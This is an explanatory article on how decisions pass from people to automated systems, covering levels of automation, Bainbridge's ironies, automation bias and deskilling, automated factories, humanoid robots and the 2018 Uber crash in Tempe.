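# Automated factories, autonomous vehicles, drones and software agents, and the gradual loss of human judgement

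## How decisions pass from people to machines, and why supervision weakens

Delegation to machines means letting a machine make or carry out a decision that a person used to make. Early examples include the thermostat, which switches a boiler on and off, and the autopilot, which holds an aircraft on course. Engineers have since extended delegation to factory production, driving, air defence, the choice of military targets, attack drones and the writing of software. They have mostly done this in small steps, usually keeping a person in place to supervise. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have warned for more than forty years that this supervision tends to weaken as the machine improves. Gradual disempowerment is a newer thesis that people could lose influence over society through many such small replacements.

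Automation is a wider term than the delegation of decisions. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines it as a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a human formerly carried out. A conveyor belt automates carrying without being given any decision to make, whereas a machine that removes faulty parts from the belt has taken over a judgement that an inspector used to make.

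### Ten levels and four functions

People can delegate decisions to machines to different degrees. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out the best-known scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, while studying remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. They thought a fully autonomous undersea robot was beyond the technology of the day, and the levels offered a way to get some of the benefit without one. Their original table ran to three pages, and most later writers use a condensed version. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) reproduce and criticise the condensed version in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*. The table below paraphrases that version and adds the example of an invented grocery app.

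| Level | Who does what | The grocery app |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything | The shopper writes a list and buys the food |
| 2 | The computer lays out all the options | The app lists everything in stock |
| 3 | The computer narrows them to a few | The app shows three possible baskets |
| 4 | The computer suggests one | The app proposes one basket, and the shopper orders it |
| 5 | The computer acts if the person approves | The app orders once the shopper taps "confirm" |
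| 6 | The computer acts unless the person vetoes in time | The app orders at 8 pm unless the shopper cancels |
| 7 | The computer acts, then has to inform the person | The app orders and sends a receipt |
| 8 | The computer informs the person only on request | The receipt sits in the account for anyone who looks |
| 9 | The computer informs the person only if it decides to | The app sends a receipt when its own rules flag the order as unusual |
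| 10 | The computer decides everything and ignores the person | The app orders, with no report and no cancel button |

The steps are small. Moving the app from level 4 to level 5 saves the shopper a few minutes at the checkout, and moving it from level 5 to level 6 saves one tap. After the second move, food arrives at the shopper's home without the shopper doing anything.

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens added a second dimension by dividing the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. A designer can automate each function to a different level. The grocery app might count what is left in the fridge and predict when the milk will run out without human help, but leave the shopper to decide what to buy and place the order.

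That arrangement is often cautious. But if software filters the options and the person has no other way to learn what they are, Johnson and colleagues doubt that the software holds the lesser power. A shopper shown only three baskets, for example, can choose only among those three. How much a person has delegated therefore depends on who gathers and analyses the information as well as on who makes the final choice.

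*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports an experiment in which people ran a simulated control task at several levels of automation. Their performance improved most when the machine carried out the actions and worked properly. When it failed, they recovered less well if they had been taken out of that part of the task.

Sheridan and Verplank also meant the scale to apply only to "a single elemental decisive step", and Sheridan later expressed surprise at how seriously people had taken it. Almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if one defines its task narrowly enough. Johnson and colleagues give the example of the Urban Challenge, a competition for driverless vehicles run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Some entrants could follow a road but could not deal with traffic, so they were fully autonomous at following roads but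 only partly autonomous at the task the organisers had set. Describing a system as working "at level 5" is therefore of little use unless one knows which decision the level refers to.

### In, on and out of the loop

A simpler set of terms, common in military policy, classifies systems by whether a person can still affect a particular action. With a **human in the loop**, the machine acts only after a person approves that action, as at level 5, where the grocery app orders nothing until the shopper taps "confirm". With a **human on the loop**, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as at level 6, where the order goes out at 8 pm unless the shopper cancels. With a **human out of the loop**, no person can intervene before the machine's action takes effect, as at level 10, where the shopper learns of the order when the van arrives.

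At levels 7 to 9, a person may be on the loop or out of it, depending on how much time they have to intervene. Suppose the app orders at 8 pm and sends a receipt, and the van leaves the depot at six the next morning. A shopper who can cancel that evening is on the loop. If the van arrives ten minutes after the order, the shopper is in practice out of the loop, even though the software is the same.

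The phrases describe what a person is able to do, not whether the person does it. A shopper who taps "confirm" every week without reading the basket is formally in the loop, but the app chooses the food. A shopper who is asleep at 8 pm is formally on the loop but cannot intervene. Level 6 in particular assumes that someone is following the computer's actions closely enough to interrupt them, yet Johnson and colleagues note that the list of functions behind the original table includes approving and starting an action but not stopping one.

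### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why supervisors fail even when they have the power to intervene. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about the process industries, where operators run a plant from a control room, and took some examples from the flight deck. She used "irony" to mean a result that is the direct opposite of what people might expect.

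Her argument starts with a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and tries to remove the operator from the system. But designers also make errors, which can become a major source of operating trouble. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, often with little support for doing them. Losing the easy parts of the job makes the difficult parts harder. The operator now mainly has to watch that the automatic system is working and, if it is not, take over or call someone more experienced.

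Taking over from an automated system requires practised skill. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly with few adjustments, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again. When the readings swing, such an operator cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last correction was clumsy. Operators also usually take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal operation.

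Knowledge decays in much the same way. People recall more quickly what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what follows, which classroom teaching does not replace. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Operators can also lose track of the current state of the process. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who has to take over from a machine in a hurry has had no time to do this.

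Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Vigilance experiments dating back to 1950 showed that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Engineers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Managers ask operators to keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. The automatic controller may even hide a fault by correcting for the drift until the drift is beyond control.

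Even a fully attentive operator cannot properly check the computer's decisions. The company installed the computer because it decides better or faster than the operator, and nobody can follow its decisions in real time. At most the operator can judge whether they look acceptable, using the same judgement that the company thought inadequate. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Hiring cheaper, unskilled monitors would not solve the problem. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), which restates her argument, points out that they would not know what to look for and would be useless if they had to take over.

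The paper is a short argument based on other people's experiments, some of which favour automation. In one, people controlled a single simple process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a cockpit simulator, a more complex setting. In another, pilots facing an emergency in an actual aircraft reported planning further ahead with the autopilot on, presumably because it freed them to think. The argument is also weaker where alarms are frequent enough to keep operators in practice, or where a plant can shut itself down at low cost.

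Bainbridge proposed several remedies, all with drawbacks. Operators could control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators, though simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen. Designers could make the computer decide by methods and at a speed that a person can follow, though this may be less efficient. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. Her "final irony" was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may need the greatest investment in training, but a firm that automates to save on staff has a strong incentive to skip that training.

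### Automation bias, automation complacency and deskilling

The weaknesses that Bainbridge did not distinguish now have separate names, which people often confuse. A driver who uses a navigation app can suffer from all of them.

**Automation bias** is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation despite contrary evidence. For example, a driver follows an app's instruction to turn left even though a sign shows that the road is closed. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes a formal definition by Mosier and colleagues that covers two kinds of mistake. People make errors of commission when they follow a wrong instruction, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the machine failed to flag it. Among doctors, the effect is reportedly strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal, according to *Artificial intelligence, bias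 and clinical safety*.

**Automation complacency** is the drop in checking that follows when a machine is usually right. For example, a driver whose satnav has given good directions for a year may stop reading road signs and miss one about a closure. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which the machine's reliability varied. People caught more of its failures when it failed more often, but even with a fairly unreliable machine they caught fewer than people who did the task by hand. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reports that operators of systems that fail once in ten million hours of use tend to underestimate the chance of any error.

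**Deskilling** is the loss of a skill because a machine now does the work that kept it in practice. For example, a driver who has followed a phone's directions for ten years might be unable to find the way across town when the battery dies, even by reading every sign.

Automation bias and complacency overlap. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, treats them as different forms of related failures of attention. Complacency appears when several tasks compete for people's attention, and simple practice does not overcome it. Training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. Both problems affect experts as well as beginners, so employers cannot rely on seniority to protect against them.

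Deskilling is the loss of a skill rather than a failure to use it, and the difference shows when people work without the machine. A doctor who misreads a scan with the software's advice but reads it correctly unaided still has the skill. A doctor who once read such scans correctly and now misreads them without the software has lost it. More time and fewer distractions may help the first doctor, but the second needs practice. Researchers have tried to measure how much skill pilots, doctors and programmers lose without practice.

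### A worked example: one reviewer, 1,000 recommendations

In an invented example, a system makes 1,000 recommendations a day and gets 1% of them, or 10, wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors lets 2 through, while one who catches 30% lets 7 through. That is 3.5 times as many, even though the system's own error rate is the same.

The records would not show the difference. The careful reviewer logs 8 errors a day and the careless one logs 3. A manager who saw logged errors fall from 8 to 3 a day could easily conclude that the machine had improved and needed less supervision.

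Now the owner raises the volume to 10,000 recommendations a day and keeps the same staff. The number of errors rises to 100. Over an eight-hour day, the reviewer's time for each recommendation falls from about 29 seconds to just under 3. Even if the catch rate stays at 80%, 20 errors get through. If rushing lowers it to 30%, 70 do. A reviewer who still spends 29 seconds on each recommendation can check only 1,000 of the 10,000. On average, that reviewer will catch 8 errors, and the other 92 will get through.

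A better machine helps, though by less than its accuracy suggests. If engineers cut the error rate to 0.1%, the 10,000 recommendations contain 10 errors again, but the reviewer now sees one error in every 1,000 items instead of one in every 100, and people are worst at spotting rare failures. At a 30% catch rate, 7 errors get through each day, compared with 2 at the beginning. Each recommendation is still safer than before, because the share of recommendations that are wrong and get through has fallen from 0.2% to 0.07%. This is a fair argument for using the machine, but it does not show that the reviewer is doing much.

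Reviewers also overrule some correct recommendations. On the first day, 990 recommendations were correct. If the careful reviewer overruled 1% of those, they would reject about 10 good decisions while stopping 8 bad ones.

### Narrow systems and general-purpose AI

Bainbridge's operators supervised **narrow systems**, machines built for one kind of task, such as steering a car or recognising fuel tanks in photographs. **General-purpose AI** means a model that can do many kinds of intellectual work, including work nobody built it for. The large language models behind today's chatbots, for example, can summarise a contract, write a program and plan a journey. The two terms differ only in breadth. A narrow system may outperform every human at its task, and a person may use a general-purpose model at level 2, only as a source of options. **Software agents**, which developers now usually build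 on general-purpose models, are programs that take a series of actions towards a goal without step-by-step instruction. The ten levels fit agents awkwardly, because Sheridan and Verplank were describing a single decision and an agent may make hundreds in one job.

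## Factories that run with few or no workers

A lights-out or dark factory runs with nobody on the floor, and is so named because robots can work without lighting. The ambition to build one dates from the 1980s, when computer-controlled machine tools seemed to make uninterrupted production possible. According to *Where are We in Lights-Out Manufacturing in 2026?* (Singh, 2026), the approach works best today in plants that make large numbers of very similar parts. A machining cell that makes the same part for weeks can run unattended overnight, with robots to load it and sensors to detect tool wear. Workshops with short, varied runs rarely recover the cost of the automation.

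### Who decides what in an automated plant

A highly automated plant still divides its decisions among several layers, which work at very different speeds. The table shows the layers for an invented plant that heats a liquid in a tank.

| Layer | What it decides | Typical speed | Where people stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety interlocks and emergency shutdown | Whether to cut the heat because the tank is too hot or empty | Under a second to a few seconds | Out of the loop |
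| Machine controllers | How much power to give the heater | Milliseconds to seconds | On the loop at best |
| Control room | What temperature to aim for, and when to switch a controller to manual | Minutes | Operators decide, or watch software that does |
| Scheduling | Which product to make next | Hours to days | Planners approve or change the plan |
| Maintenance | When to stop the heater for repair | Days to months | Technicians usually decide, and do the work |

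An interlock is a simple fixed rule, such as one that keeps a heater from starting while its tank is empty. Engineers try to keep the most important ones on separate equipment so they still work if the layers above fail.

For the machine controllers, most process plants use PID control, which stands for proportional, integral and derivative. The controller measures the error *e*, the gap between the target and the actual reading, and sets its output *u* by a formula:

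*u* = *K*p × *e* + *K*i × ∫*e* d*t* + *K*d × d*e*/d*t*

The first term depends on the present error, the second on the error that has built up over time, and the third on how fast the error is changing. Engineers choose a constant to multiply each term. If the tank should be at 80 °C but is at 76 °C, a constant of 5 on the first term adds 20 percentage points to the heater's power.

PID control works poorly when several disturbances happen at once, such as a change in the weather and a change in the raw material, according to the Japanese control-systems maker Yokogawa (2022). Many plants therefore add advanced process control, which uses a mathematical model to predict how the plant will respond and keeps adjusting the controllers' targets. This also works poorly when liquids vaporise quickly or their composition changes a lot, so experienced operators then take over and set the valves themselves.

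Maintenance has been hard to automate. Many firms have built "digital twins", software models of their machines that use live data to forecast wear. Singh reports that many of these are dashboards that cannot act on the equipment, so someone has to be in the building to read them.

### Xiaomi's phone factory in Changping

The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi opened a phone factory in Changping, a district of Beijing, in 2024. At first it often called the plant a "Dark Factory", according to All About Industries. Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, said in a video reported by New Atlas that all of the key processes on the plant's 11 production lines were automated. Xiaomi also says that the plant's software adjusts the machines automatically, using readings from tens of thousands of sensors. *Inside Xiaomi's near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds* (Huy Duc, 2026), an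 article illustrated with the company's own photographs, gives the example of the software recalculating the pump pressure when the weather makes an adhesive thicker.

Journalists who went inside found the lights on and many people at work. *Inside Xiaomi's Beijing factory* (Zhakiyanova, 2026) describes bright white halls where automated carts carry components and about 220 workers oversee a 310-metre line. The workers inspect phones, step in when something goes wrong and make the final decisions on quality. In *Factory visit at Xiaomi*, Schmidt describes people cleaning camera lenses under a microscope, a job that still needs human precision. Xiaomi had invited him, showed him about 100 metres of line and forbade photography, so his visit was not an independent inspection either.

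Both visitors repeat Xiaomi's figure of 81% automation without saying what it is a percentage of. If it refers to the 200 or so steps in making a phone, people still do about 38 of them.

The labour saving is easier to judge. In a comparison that Schmidt gives, presumably from Xiaomi, a conventional line makes 300 phones an hour with 450 people, while the Changping line makes 600 with 220. If everyone counted is at work at the same time, labour per phone has fallen from 90 minutes to 22. That is a large saving, but the plant still uses too much human labour to be a dark factory.

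Some of the publicity was also wrong about speed. SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone* points out that the advertised "one phone per second" does not match an output of 10 million phones a year, which is one every 3.15 seconds. The revised figures do not fit together well either. One line making 600 phones an hour around the clock would produce 5.3 million a year, so two lines could make 10 million, and 11 would make about 58 million. Perhaps some of the lines do other work or are idle much of the time.

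The Changping workers are mostly on the loop, in the previous section's terms. The software runs the line and sounds an alarm when a reading deviates, and technicians then intervene. The frequency of these interventions would be a better measure of the plant's independence than the 81% figure, but neither visitor reports it.

### A distillation column under learned control

The flow through a chemical plant changes with the weather and the raw material. At a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, operators purified butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, in a distillation column, a tall tower that separates liquids by their boiling points. Most of the process already ran automatically, but on one column operators still adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. They had to keep the liquid at the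 right level, keep the product within its specification and use as much waste heat as possible, and these aims conflicted.

Yokogawa and JSR, the chemical company that then owned the plant, used a reinforcement learning algorithm for this job. Such an algorithm tries out actions, receives a score for the results and gradually learns which actions score well in which situations. Letting it experiment on a real column would have been dangerous, so the companies trained it on a simulator. Engineers then compared its choices with past operating records and live data, and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. When they could not explain what it was doing, they sent it back for more training.

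For the next six months, the algorithm recommended valve settings and operators typed in the ones they accepted. The companies then let the algorithm move the valves itself, and it ran the column for 35 days without a break, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. At their earlier pace, operators would have made about 3,360 rounds of adjustments in that time. Yokogawa reported that the column made only saleable product and that people "basically" did not need to intervene.

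Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant had formally adopted the system in March 2023, after almost a year of further testing. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at the present owner, ENEOS Materials, said in 2026 that it had run for more than four years with no problems caused by the model. During the first year it handled temperature swings of about 40 °C between seasons and used about 40% less steam than manual control. These results come from the vendor and its customer, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's article. Still, four years of routine use is stronger evidence than a demonstration, since a manufacturer has little reason to keep a controller that spoils its product.

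The companies set fixed rules that limit what the algorithm can do, kept the old alarms and interlocks in force, and let operators switch the algorithm off. But operators on this column would then have to adjust two valves by hand, which they no longer get to practise. Bainbridge's argument about fading skills applies here almost exactly. Control Global's account does not mention any regular manual sessions. Yokogawa even listed it as a safety benefit that the plant no longer needed highly experienced operators at the valves day and night.

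JSR's production manager said in 2022 that the people who kept the industry's plants safe were ageing and that there were too few others to replace them. If that is right, the plant would have lost much of the skill even without automation.

### Five million robots, and a few humanoids

Factories worldwide had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier and over twice as many as seven years before. The figures come from the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published in September 2026. Companies installed more than 600,000 robots during 2025, including 354,000 (59%) in China and almost 38,500 in the United States, which ranked second. The federation expects installations to reach 806,000 a year by 2029.

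These numbers are a poor guide to how many decisions people have handed over. A welding arm that repeats one programmed path all day counts as a robot, while the algorithm in Yokkaichi does not.

Humanoid robots, which have arms, hands and sometimes legs, are meant to work in places built for people and switch between jobs. In late 2026 most are still in trials, and they are slower than workers on most tasks. UBTech, a leading Chinese maker, says its latest robots are 30 to 50% as productive as humans, and only on certain tasks, according to The Irish Times' *Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer* (2026). The company hopes to reach 80% by 2027. For now, people have to change the robot's hands between tasks, according to VnExpress' *Humanoid robots only half as efficient as humans*. UBTech is preparing for much larger sales, and in September 2026 it opened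 a plant in Liuzhou designed to build more than 10,000 robots a year, according to Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026).

BMW has published unusually detailed figures on Figure 02, a robot made by the US company Figure AI that spent ten months placing sheet-metal parts for welding at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. BMW says the robot handled more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 operating hours, or one every 50 seconds. It also says the robot worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, but 1,250 hours is only 125 such shifts, or about six months' worth. The target was zero human interventions, and the robot's forearm proved prone to failure, according to heise online's *Humanoid robot Figure 02 helps build over 30,000 BMW X3s*. In August 2026 BMW was testing a Figure robot on a different job at Spartanburg, moving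 components from containers into trolleys. The plant's logistics chief said the humanoids were "still slower than humans", according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*.

BMW has also begun a pilot in Leipzig with AEON, a humanoid on wheels from Hexagon. BMWBlog reported that the carmaker wanted two of them in full production by the end of 2026. Hexagon has a larger plan with the parts maker Schaeffler, which could eventually take 1,000 robots. Arnaud Robert, the president of Hexagon's robotics business, told Koetsier (2026), in *1,000 humanoid robots. 1 factory*, that the company cares most about how long a robot takes over each task and how often a person has to help. He expects factories to still have people in them, and wants robots to move to wherever work is piling up while skilled workers solve problems.

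People's Daily Online's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) reports that a robot called the G2 can tap a hole in as little as 12.9 seconds on a Chinese production line for seat-belt parts, where a worker took about 18. Tapping holes in identical metal parts suits any robot, but cloth is harder to handle because it stretches and slips. In *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026), from the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, the chief executive of the Chinese company Aitu said its garment robots work at 20 to 30% of human speed. The reporter watched one take ten seconds to bring a piece of fabric to the table.

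Slow robots can still pay for themselves if they work long hours or do jobs nobody wants. Aitu expects its robot to pay for itself in about 18 months. Ben Armstrong of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology is less convinced. He told the New York Times that humanoids can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem". Simpler machines can already do many repetitive jobs more cheaply.

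### Deaths and injuries

Robots kill few workers in the United States. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (2023), by Larry Layne of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, identified 41 deaths in national records of fatal work injuries. That is about 1.6 a year, out of roughly 5,000 deaths a year from injuries at work. Stationary robots were involved in 83% of the cases. In 78%, a robot moving under its own power struck the victim, often during maintenance on the robot. Layne relied on keyword searches, so he will have missed any death whose record did not mention a robot.

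In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) identified 77 robot accidents among the severe injuries that employers reported to the US workplace safety regulator between 2015 and 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, typically amputating fingers or fracturing the head or torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, mostly breaking legs and feet. The true total is higher, because the reports leave out states that run their own safety programmes.

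A death in South Korea in November 2023 fits Layne's pattern. A robot that lifted boxes of peppers onto pallets crushed a man who had come to check its sensor, apparently because it misidentified him as a box.

These harms have to be weighed against the injuries that robots prevent by taking over dangerous work. Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial robots, workers' safety, and health*, found that injury rates fell in the parts of the United States where industry adopted more robots. Deaths related to drugs or alcohol rose in the same places, which the researchers linked to the pressure that robots put on local jobs.

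### Losing the feel of the process

Automation can also change how well workers understand the plant, which accident records do not capture. The classic study of this is *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) by Shoshana Zuboff of Harvard Business School, who spent time in American pulp and paper mills while they were installing computer control. Operators who had worked beside the vats and judged the pulp by its look, smell and feel now sat in a control room and read numbers on a screen. Many told her they felt cut off from the process, and some did not trust a reading until they had gone out to look.

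Zuboff called the old abilities action-centred skills, physical skills that workers often could not put into words. The new job needed what she called intellective skill, the ability to work out from data what was happening inside the pipes. She did not think the change had to be a loss. Where managers gave operators good information and the freedom to use it, some came to understand their process better than before. But managers were often reluctant to give them either, because their own authority had rested partly on such knowledge.

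Her evidence comes from interviews and observation at a handful of sites. It shows convincingly how the change felt, but she did not measure whether the operators made more mistakes afterwards. The operators she studied could compare the screen with years of memories from the floor, which someone hired straight into the control room cannot do.

The same kind of knowledge is now an obstacle to further automation. According to the article on Aitu, veteran workers in chemical plants know at once what a certain vibration or noise level means, and teaching this to robots will take time. If those workers retire before anyone has recorded what they know, neither the robots nor the next operators will have it.

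### Retreats at Toyota and Tesla

Toyota decided that it had lost too much of this knowledge. *"Gods" Make Comeback at Toyota as Humans Steal Jobs From Robots* (Craig Trudell, Yuki Hagiwara and Ma Jie, Bloomberg, 2014) describes the company's response. Under Mitsuru Kawai, a veteran of the shop floor, Toyota set up about 100 workspaces in its Japanese factories where people made parts by hand. At one plant, workers took over from machines the job of hammering metal into crankshafts. What they learned helped Toyota cut waste in crankshaft production by 10% and shorten the production line. Kawai reasoned that a machine only repeats what it has been taught, so somebody must know the work well enough to improve it.

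Toyota kept using robots, but it also kept a small amount of manual work as a source of skill and ideas, much as Bainbridge had recommended for control rooms. It could point to a saving that helped pay for this work.

Tesla's retreat from automation was less planned. In 2017 and 2018 the company tried to automate much more of the assembly of its Model 3 car than other manufacturers did, and fell far behind its production targets. It removed a complicated network of conveyor belts and brought in more people. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote in April 2018 that the excessive automation was his own mistake and that "humans are underrated." One robot kept failing to pick up the fibreglass mats it was meant to lay on top of battery packs. Engineers spent a good deal of effort improving the robot before it was found that the car did not need the mats.

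A person who had to lay the mats all day might have raised that question, which the robot could not do. Tesla's trouble came more from automating a process that nobody yet understood than from workers losing an old skill. The company still pursued robots afterwards. According to Carscoops, in 2026 it stopped making two car models in part of its California factory to make room to build its Optimus humanoid robot.

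### What fences, interlocks and emergency stops can do

Factories protect people well from robot arms. A fence keeps people out of the arm's reach, and an interlock on the gate cuts power to the motors if someone opens it. Anyone nearby can press an emergency stop. Engineers design these devices so that a broken wire or a power cut also stops the machine. Their main advantage over the human monitors described in the previous section is that they don't depend on a supervisor staying alert for eight hours.

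Fences protect people less well when somebody has to go inside to repair or reprogram the robot, which is probably why maintenance appears so often in Layne's records. The usual precaution is to disconnect the power and padlock the switch, but a technician who needs to see the robot move cannot always do this.

Interlocks also can't replace human judgement about the process, because they react only when a reading crosses a limit that an engineer chose in advance. Suppose a phone factory receives a bad batch of adhesive, and the software gradually raises the pump pressure to compensate. Every reading stays within its limits, so no interlock trips, and the factory makes thousands of phones whose backs will come loose in a year. An experienced worker might notice that the glue smelled wrong. An emergency stop would halt the line, but only if someone already suspected a problem and pressed it,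 and they would still have to work out what to do next.

In 2025 the International Organization for Standardization published the first full revision since 2011 of ISO 10218, its safety standard for industrial robots. One part covers the robot itself, and the other covers the complete installation, including grippers and fences. The new edition is more explicit about which safety functions a robot needs and how reliable they must be. It incorporates earlier guidance on robots that share a space with people, including limits on how hard they may press or hit someone, and adds cybersecurity requirements. It also replaces the idea of a "collaborative robot" with that of a collaborative application, since the same arm may be harmless holding a sponge but dangerous holding a blade.

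The standard is voluntary, though manufacturers commonly use it to show that they have met their legal duties. The European Union's Machinery Regulation is binding and applies from 20 January 2027. If a component performs a safety function and its behaviour evolves through machine learning, an independent body must assess it. Machines that learn must not act beyond their defined task and space of movement. Manufacturers must also make it possible to record the safety-related decisions of such software and keep the data for a year.

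A controller like the one in Yokkaichi would probably not need the independent assessment if a European plant installed it, because it adjusts valves while separate interlocks keep the process safe. That is sensible with regard to explosions and injuries, but neither the standard nor the regulation requires a plant to show that its operators could still run the process by hand.

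## Cars: the inattentive safety driver, driver assistance and the driverless taxi

A factory can put a fence around its robots, but an automated car has to share the street with pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers. Companies therefore started with a person at the wheel. In a test car, this is a paid operator who takes over if the software fails. In a private car with driver assistance, the owner does the same job, while a driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel.

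Engineers usually classify these cars on a scale from 0 to 5 set by SAE International, a standards body. This scale is separate from Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver is still on the loop and must watch the road at all times. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when the car alerts them. At Level 4, the car drives without supervision under set conditions, such as within one city, so a passenger in a Level 4 taxi is out of the loop.

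### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own automated driving system, had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. The table is based on the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

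| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the software took Herzberg for | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Standing still or driving along the next lane |
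| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's path; held off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 41 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 | – | The operator turned the wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg when the car was about 350 feet away, but the software never correctly predicted her path. It predicted an object's path from its past positions and a typical goal for that kind of object, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her past positions. It gave unknown objects no goal and treated them as stationary. Uber had not programmed it to give pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road, although Uber's operators told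 investigators that they routinely encountered people doing so.

With 1.2 seconds left, the software recognised an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that needed braking harder than 0.71 g or more abrupt than a set limit. It then held off braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but it did not alert the operator when that second began. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the delay, the software was designed to brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision, not just to make a crash less severe.

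Without that choice, Herzberg might have survived. By a rough calculation, braking at a steady 0.71 g starting 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the speed at impact from 39 mph to about 17. Real brakes take a moment to build up force, so the actual speed would have been somewhat higher.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk with its own system on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other 3. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, also found that a standard XC90 either avoided a dummy with a bicycle or slowed a lot before hitting it.

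Uber relied on the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, to handle everything the software could not. She was looking down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same road. In the three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times, the last time from about six seconds before the impact until one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

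Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. The investigators called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency.

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and the other to record events on a laptop. It then fitted a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. The change also removed a colleague who might have seen Herzberg or told Vasquez to look up. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. In those they watched between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones, and they dismissed nine. Uber therefore knew about the problem both before and after it removed the second person.

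Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two people in each car and a camera that raised an alert when the driver looked away for several seconds. It also removed the one-second delay and changed the software to keep an object's past positions after reclassifying it. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the car with the new software braked more than four seconds before the original impact occurred and avoided Herzberg.

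### The moral crumple zone

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators as contributing factors, along with Arizona's lax supervision of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

Prosecutors declined to charge Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*. The authorities said she had been watching a television show on her phone. Her lawyers said she was looking at an Uber messaging program on her work phone while the show played on another phone on the passenger seat. One of them told the judge that with nobody else in the car, a crash was only a matter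 of time.

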